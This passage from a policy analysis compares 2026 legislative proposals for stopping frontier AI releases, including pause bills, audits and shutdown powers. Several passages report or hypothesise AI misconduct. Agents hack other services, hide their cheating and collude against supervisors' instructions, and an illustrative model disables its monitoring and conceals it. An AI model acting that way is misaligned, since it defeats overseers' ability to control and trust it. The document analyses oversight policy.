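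Baker Botts, a law firm, points out that no known incident at the leading labs has caused harm on that scale. The power could still apply, because it concerns foreseeable harm rather than past harm, but it would be hard to use against a misaligned model. If evaluators found that a model concealed its aims during testing, for example, the finding would be alarming but would fall well short of showing that a billion-dollar loss was near. The $1 billion standard therefore could not serve as a readiness test for alignment, because a model can be far from ready without being about to cause a disaster.

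**Refusal and appeal.** The remedies in the June framework are fines, a ban on deploying further models until the lab has corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. A lab could release a model without waiting for clearance, and the agency would step in if it found a violation. Despite the comparison with aircraft, this is closer to a power to recall a model and block the next one than to approval before release.

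The framework also does not specify whether a ban on deployment would cover a model that only a lab's own staff use, though it would require labs to report on the risks of models they deploy internally.

Anthropic offers two options for appeals. The agency could impose a remedy itself, which the lab could challenge through a fast court procedure. Or the agency could be required to sue, with a temporary order available in an emergency, which would lapse if no court upheld it. The model would stay off the market during a lab's challenge, but it would stay on the market during a government suit unless the government got a temporary order. A six-month case could last longer than the model's time at the frontier, so the side that benefits from delay may win whatever the court finally decides. The later draft bill would make the government sue, and only the Commerce Department could ask a federal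 judge in Washington to halt the model.

### Can the evaluator stop a release?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make testing compulsory but leave the lab free to ignore the result. It is the company's blueprint for the binding framework it called for on the day of the June order. Testing by CAISI before release would become compulsory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The lab would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, for whatever reason, the lab could release the model without penalty.

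In some respects OpenAI's plan would tell the government more about alignment than Anthropic's. It names misalignment among the risks that labs must evaluate, and it would have outside assessors periodically examine highly capable models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's follow-up, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that CAISI could help prevent harm before it occurs instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. But under the plan, that would happen only if the lab took CAISI's advice.

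In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission does not really control release. Khan thinks disclosure and liability would be enough for most of the risks the blueprint covers, but not for the catastrophic ones, because a developer could publish a warning and release the model anyway, and a lawsuit afterward would not undo the disaster.

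Her sharpest criticism is that the deadline would lift the requirement just when CAISI had too much to do, so the law would be weakest when several powerful models arrived at once. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. Khan grants that OpenAI has a respectable reason for its design, which is to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and the public. A deadline also stops an understaffed agency from blocking a model simply by not reviewing it. An extension with a fixed end would keep some of that protection, though the law would still need a rule for what happens if the agency misses the second deadline.

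A draft bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further than OpenAI's plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks, based on unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with them. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court, so the lab would have to sue rather than the government. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not agreed on how strong the power should be or who would run the tests.

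The draft would also create a duty of care, requiring labs to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators debated letting the commerce secretary ask a lab for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Unlike an approval requirement, a duty of care lets a lab release a product first and be held responsible for it later.

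Accounts of the bill's emphasis differ. Warner, who was reviewing it in mid-September, said that much of it dealt with reports after an incident, and objected that the country could not wait for something to go wrong (Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*). Cruz said he aimed to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which might leave out alignment. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By September 14, nobody had published a text. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that by November Cruz was talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

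On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give an AI Safety Board access to frontier models 45 days before release. He sought unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can stop. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), which cites Warner's office. The bill's failure is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote, since only one senator had to object and Cruz was negotiating a rival bill.

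In July Warner had introduced a different bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would set up an AI risk board at NIST. Labs would have to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A lab that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That comes to $36.5 million a year, or about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. For the largest labs, the minimum fine would be small. As in the two-lab example, it would deter a lab only if it exceeded what the lab gained by releasing early.

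A power to refuse release can give alignment researchers more time than advance access does, because a refusal can last until the problem is fixed. Warner's bills would give the government 21 or 45 days with a model, and the June executive order offers up to 30. Those periods give testers time to examine a model, but give researchers little time to fix a deep problem with its aims.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If nobody acts |
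|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way (Sexton) | CAISI or licensed private auditors | The vetting body | The model waits |
| Senate negotiators' draft (Stan) | In dispute | The government; the lab can sue | Not settled |
| Anthropic's June framework (Anthropic) | Independent evaluators | A government agency, directly or through a court | The lab can release |
| Anthropic's later draft bill (Baker Botts) | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | The lab can release |
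| OpenAI's blueprint (OpenAI) | CAISI | Only the lab | The lab can release after the deadline |

Only Third Way's proposal clearly requires approval before release. It is also the least developed, since Sexton gives criteria for a good law but doesn't draft one. He wants any decision to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, but he sets no numerical standard or deadline. He criticizes the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license IVOs, because it doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether it should be.

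### The Fable 5 directive

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Two days later, the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, according to Sexton. Anthropic's statement on the directive, which Sexton cites, named a second model, Mythos 5.

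Another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted administration officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. According to a Wall Street Journal headline in Sexton's notes, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials led to the crackdown. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

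Sexton objects that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation or on a finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and he wonders whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Defense Department. Sexton writes as an advocate, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish. Still, the episode suggests that the United States has some power to block models, even though Trump's executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing only ten days earlier.

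A law that only created a new procedure might not have prevented this, because it would have left the government's old powers in place. If OpenAI's blueprint had been in force, CAISI would have tested Fable 5 before release, but the other company could still have found the jailbreak afterwards, and the government could still have issued its directive. Sexton's criteria would require more openness about evaluations, but they would not ban using export controls to stop a model. He also concedes that giving CAISI the power to decide on releases could invite the same kind of White House interference.

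Anthropic's later draft bill comes closest to fixing this problem. It would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, but this would change little because the bureau that handles export controls is part of that department. The bill's requirement that the department go before a judge matters more. Under that requirement, Fable 5 would have stayed available unless the department showed that the jailbreak created a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

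The rule that provides this protection would also slow the government down if a released model were dangerous and officials had only early signs of it. The June framework's temporary orders are a reasonable compromise, because they let an agency act at once but lapse unless a court agrees. Anthropic, the company subject to the directive, has an obvious interest in the clause, though any lab that has fallen out with an administration would benefit from it.

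No procedure for blocking models would cover every way the government can pressure a lab. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk without suspending any model, and officials can still put pressure on a lab through contracts or investigations. A statute could require evidence and equal treatment when the government formally stops a release, but it could not guarantee that a lab that voluntarily delays a model is doing so for safety reasons.

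## Laws that would halt advanced development first

An approval law works only if someone can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Testers have begun to do this for hacking and biological weapons risks, but no accepted test of alignment exists. Some people conclude that no current model could honestly pass such a test, and that labs should stop building stronger models until the government has rules and researchers have alignment methods.

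A halt to development avoids two problems that would face an agency that must approve frontier models and takes alignment seriously. The agency could refuse every model because it cannot verify that any of them is aligned. The models would then stay inside the labs, where they could help build their successors, which would be more capable and no easier to check. Or the agency could approve models based on tests that measure something other than alignment, which would give the public false assurance.

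Several accidents in 2026 support part of this argument. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the ones cited by Senator Bernie Sanders's office. OpenAI's agents got into four other publicly available services besides Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations, and a Meta model hacked another company. All of this happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

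Some lab employees want a halt too. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their opinions don't establish how much a halt would lower the risk.

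The case for a halt is weakest on what researchers would do during it. OpenAI learned how its agents collude by running very capable agents, and researchers limited to weaker models might have missed it. Supporters of a halt can reply that nobody yet understands existing models, so there is plenty to study without training new ones. That reply is convincing for a short halt, but less so for a long one if the worst behaviour appears only in more capable models.

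### Two earlier calls for a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who founded the AI lab xAI the same year. The letter asked labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. The labs kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

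The institute followed this in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. No country enacted the ban, but in 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited both the letter and the statement in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law.

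### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders later targeted the models themselves with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are in committee.

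The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

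Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals, the plan would give the government a say before training begins. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which would include internal use. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

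Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals acting outside a company, who violate the law recklessly. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. They would also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

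In the two-lab example, fines stopped working once they exceeded what a company could pay. Prison has no such limit, because the executive who decides to go ahead cannot pass the sentence on to shareholders. The threat of prison would probably deter executives even if the government caught only some offenders. But a law with harsher penalties has to define the offence more precisely.

Even some safety advocates think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

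### What a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would catch

The pause would cover systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan takes this figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, and Landes gives the same one.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted over 30 models of that scale. The pause would therefore forbid training many new models besides those that set records for computation. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, which is about five times GPT-4's estimated total.

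If a data-center chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips would do so in about three. A company could therefore come under the pause without owning one of the largest data centers. The Sanders-Casar bill would require a developer at that level to stop, whereas Anthropic's framework uses the same threshold only as part of deciding which developers must have their models evaluated.

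A good deal of AI work could continue during the pause. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment, so a lab could still train a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion fragments, which would take about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Over time, better algorithms would make models trained with that many operations more capable.

Existing models would mostly stay in use. Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. Limiting training also does not limit how many copies of a model a lab can run, and the Hugging Face attack involved over a thousand agents working together. The department could order such agents disconnected, but it would still be hiring staff for much of the pause.

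The law would be harder to apply to further training of an existing model. If it counts every operation ever used to train a model, it would forbid even a little extra training to correct dangerous behaviour in an advanced system. If it counts only new operations, a lab could keep improving a large model in instalments of just under 10²⁵ operations. A pause meant to help alignment research would need an exemption for safety repairs and a rule against instalments. The exemption would be difficult to enforce, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

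The pause would not bind labs abroad. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei took a similar position in February, according to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but American labs would have to stop before any were reached.

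### Defining superintelligence before it exists

The sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence once. On September 3, Sanders and Casar defined it as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This wording would also have banned artificial general intelligence, a less advanced stage that Roll Call describes as equaling human reasoning. It might have covered products already on sale, since current models match people at a broad range of written tasks.

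The September 23 press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as an AI that "exceeds" human performance and capabilities across most domains. An AI also qualifies if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

The new wording still doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. Suppose there are 100 domains of human thought, and a model beats the typical adult in 90 of them, the typical professional in 55, and the best specialist in 20. It would be superintelligent compared with the typical adult or professional, but not compared with the best specialist. A court would also need a list of domains, and the answer could depend on whether the list included running a business or comforting a patient.

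Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity by letting it try. The answer also depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and how good the world's defences are, so a model could become illegal when it is run on more computers. A lab has to judge all this before training, because building a superintelligent model is a crime even if the lab only built it to find out whether it would be superintelligent.

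The sponsors' answer is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The list is more useful than the definition because testers can look for these signs in existing models. It would also help a prosecutor show that an executive had been reckless if the lab saw the signs and carried on.

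Accounts differ on what would happen to a model that showed dangerous capabilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans every system with the capacity to deceive, it could outlaw most current chatbots, because any model that can write a convincing liar in a novel has that capacity. An alignment test would instead check whether the model deceives the people it works for. Sanders and Casar would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that a lab could at least sometimes repair a model instead of destroying it.

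The bill's ban on superintelligence would apply even to a system that everyone agreed was perfectly aligned, and the department would supervise that system's destruction. Unlike the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, the ban has no conditions for lifting it, so only a new act of Congress could end it. People who want time to solve alignment and people who never want superintelligence can both support the pause, but they would disagree about the ban once alignment research succeeded.

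### When the pause would end

The pause would end once a department was in place to regulate AI. The sponsors want its rules and review processes to "ensure safe and secure development and deployment", but no one would have to find that any model was aligned, or that researchers had learned how to check whether a model was aligned. The department could meet the condition by hiring its staff and publishing rules that required testing only for weapons and hacking.

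If the department's rules required strong evidence of alignment before approval, each model would have to wait for the research, and case-by-case refusals would replace the general pause. This would resemble Carlsmith's preference for standards that apply again at each new level of capability. But the department's leaders would decide whether to require that evidence, and the president picks the head of a cabinet department. An administration that wanted rapid development could write lenient rules and end the pause within months.

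The pause could instead last for years, however much alignment research progressed, if the department were never fully staffed. This might happen if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary or Congress withheld the money to hire staff. CAISI, a far smaller body, had no permanent head in November.

Congress could instead tie the end of the pause to alignment, for instance by requiring the bill's scientific advisory board to certify that evaluators can reliably detect hidden aims in models of a given size. This would be a real test of readiness, but it would give a few scientists control over an entire industry, and a board with members as pessimistic as Soares and Yudkowsky might never certify anything. A fixed expiry date would guard against an endless halt, but unless Congress voted to renew the pause, training could resume before the research was ready.

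## Laws that rely on disclosure, audits and emergency orders

Sanders and Casar would make the labs stop until rules are in place. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union instead let labs train and release frontier models, but require them to disclose how they handle the dangers. Two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives would add a power to stop a model once there is evidence that it is dangerous.

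### The case for leaving release to the labs

A disclosure law can take effect before there is a test of alignment, which an agency that had to approve every model would need from the start. Under such a law, labs have to write down which dangers they look for, what they found and what went wrong, and officials can use these records to work out what a sensible test would be. Anthropic supported the state laws partly for this reason.

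Supporters also doubt that the government could do the testing itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and compete with one another. The Commerce Department would license them and intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This argument is stronger because CAISI is small and has no director.

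This approach gives alignment researchers information, but it gives them extra time only if officials stop a model. A lab that reports honestly can release a model whose alignment nobody has verified.

### What is already law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models about every three months. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

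The European Union's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights from theft.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
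| **Training compute** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| **Revenue test for the main duties** | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
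| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft came out in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office describes all three state laws as closely related.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned labs from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped that ban from the final law.

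The European Commission is the only authority in the table that can keep a model off the market. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks the fine, which could reach €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Labs can sign a code of practice to show they comply, and it lists loss of control among the risks they must assess, so misalignment could be grounds for a recall. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and its power covers only the European market.

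### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a long discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which already relied on IVOs, the licensed private auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), IVOs would have audited the largest labs twice a year and reported to CAISI's director, under provisions that expired after three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws.

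On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. They shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, removed the three-year expiry and added an emergency power to stop a model.

The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grow with the size of the developer:

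- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model by the day of its release.
- A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and pay for an independent audit every year.
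- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain an IVO.

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded lab with nothing to sell would still have to report. But officials could only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train, officials could not lower the thresholds to cover them.

An IVO would get access to the lab's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as released models. At least every six months, it would report to the lab and the government at the same time. The IVO would judge whether the lab's own framework is good enough, while the annual auditor mainly checks whether the lab followed it.

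The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $40 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. A very profitable model could meet the standard even if nobody knew whether it was aligned, and IVOs would have to guess at the probability of disaster.

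The bill gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control, once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. An IVO has 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary after determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for a catastrophic risk are 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the same as in Anthropic's later draft bill. The harm must come from a single incident involving a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

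After such an alert, or on other evidence, the Secretary could suspend a model's release, internal use or development. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The lab could get a hearing inside the department, but no court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

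Section 8, which contains this power, would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if that were its basis. The government might still get around the limit by giving a different reason.

The department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs, and the largest labs would not have to retain one until a year after the first licence. If the department met its deadline and licensed an IVO at once, the audit requirement would begin about a year and a half after enactment. The emergency power has no such delay.

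Trahan is already rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, but that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. She released a summary on November 19 but had not released the text a week later.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. H.R. 9917 is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

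The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system only if the computing power used to develop it is worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million would rent 40 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If prices halved, the same money would buy 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the bill would cover fewer models.

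The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Read literally, the bill requires the $500 million to come from the covered technology itself, and a model released this year earned nothing last year. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap when it makes the yearly updates to the definitions that the bill requires.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

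The bill's definition of an incident addresses alignment more directly than anything in the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. An incident occurs when a system resists a lawful shutdown, conceals a capability or intention from monitoring, or pursues a goal its developer and operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million, far less harm than a FRONTIER order requires. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

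A company could owe up to $2 million for each day it violated the law, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The higher figure comes to $7.3 billion a year, a significant sum even for a large lab. Unlike a FRONTIER order, a shutdown order would have no expiry date, so a company that fixed the problem would still need the department or a court to lift it.

### From a worrying test to a stop

Suppose a lab that meets all the size thresholds plans to release a new model on day 30. On day 0, the model disables a monitoring program during a test designed to provoke deception, and hides what it did. On day 10, staff learn from old logs that the model did the same thing during ordinary work, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

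California's law and the FRONTIER Act would not require the test result on day 0 to be reported as an incident, because both exempt deception in a test designed to elicit it. The discovery on day 10 would count as an incident. California would get a report by day 25 and New York, once its law is in effect, by day 13, but neither state could stop the release on day 30.

In Europe, the lab might not have to report an incident, since nobody has been harmed. The Commission could act against the model once it was on sale there, but the AI Act sets no timetable for a recall, so one could take weeks or many months.

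Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would report the incident by day 13. Suppose its IVO investigates and concludes on day 15 that a catastrophe is imminent. If everyone except the Secretary used nearly all the time allowed, events would go as follows:

- **Day 18:** The IVO alerts the Commerce Secretary, who issues a provisional order that day, covering both release and internal use.
- **Day 28:** The lab asks for a hearing.
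- **Day 58:** The Secretary rules against the lab.
- **Day 60:** The Secretary issues a final order, three days before the provisional one would have lapsed.
- **Day 150:** The final order lapses, unless the Secretary makes a new finding that the danger is still imminent.

The order would delay the release by at least 120 days. It could also stop alignment researchers from studying the model, though the bill lets the Secretary exempt particular uses. An order meant to help fix the model would need to exempt their research.

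If the IVO decided that the model was deceptive but not about to cause a catastrophe, it would have until day 22 to send a report withdrawing its earlier assurance. The lab would have until day 29 to answer, and the IVO until day 36 to judge whether the proposed fixes were adequate. The lab could release the model on day 30, six days before that judgement was due. The bill does not require the lab to wait for the IVO's opinion, though it directs the Commerce Department to write rules on when a lab must take corrective action, and those rules might prevent such a release.

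The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the model before its release. Suppose the model hides an action from monitoring while working for a customer on day 40, and the lab notices at once but takes the full 15 days to report it. A shutdown order could follow on day 56, after the model had been on the market for 26 days. The lab would have until day 58 to ask the department to reconsider. The department would have to answer within five days of the request, and no answer would count as a refusal. The model would stay shut down during this process.

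### Who judges, and who pays the auditor

In the Third Way memo, Sexton objects that in the milder FRONTIER case, the lab releases a model its own auditor distrusts without anyone having to decide whether it should. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without support from other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

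Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His alternative, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would have the National Security Agency examine models for 30 days before release, and the agency's review could be extended by another 30. Labs would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. But the reviews would focus on cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, so they might miss a deceptive model that lacked dangerous skills in those areas.

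Defenders of the FRONTIER Act can reply that requiring a judgement is of little use if nobody knows how to make it. An official who had to rule on every model would either guess or rely on the lab's evidence. This is a good reason not to require a general verdict on alignment yet, but it does not justify letting a lab release a model after its auditor has found a specific, serious problem. In those cases, the bill could delay release until the IVO gives its opinion, without requiring approval for every model.

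The other complaint is about a conflict of interest, because each lab would choose and pay its IVO. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, says lawmakers there are dealing with the same conflict as they consider mandatory audits, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

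The usual reply is that public companies also pay their auditors. After Enron's collapse in 2001, Congress kept that arrangement and created a board to oversee the auditors. The FRONTIER Act likewise relies on oversight. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That exception would give it a reason to put its doubts in writing. The department could also order a second assessment to check the first, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it.

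These safeguards are substantial, but perhaps five companies are large enough to need an IVO, while accounting firms have thousands of possible clients. An IVO that lost one client could lose a fifth of the market. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would remove one of the main reasons for an auditor to be strict. Having the government assign IVOs to labs, as Anthropic has suggested for evaluators, would reduce the pressure to please a client.

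It would not settle what the IVO should measure. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at the panel Keith covered that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An auditor can use standards of that kind to check whether a lab documents its tests and follows its procedures. But the auditor could certify both for the model in the example and still be unable to tell whether it would disable its monitoring again.

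## A common pace agreed by the labs, with government backing

Congress has passed none of the federal bills described so far. Even if it passed the FRONTIER Act tomorrow, the largest labs would not need a licensed auditor for about a year and a half. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a METR finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for 18 months, AI systems could complete tasks more than 20 times as long as they can now.

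Some people therefore want the labs to agree on a common pace without waiting for a law. Governments would at first only permit the agreement, then check that the labs keep to it, and eventually make it compulsory.

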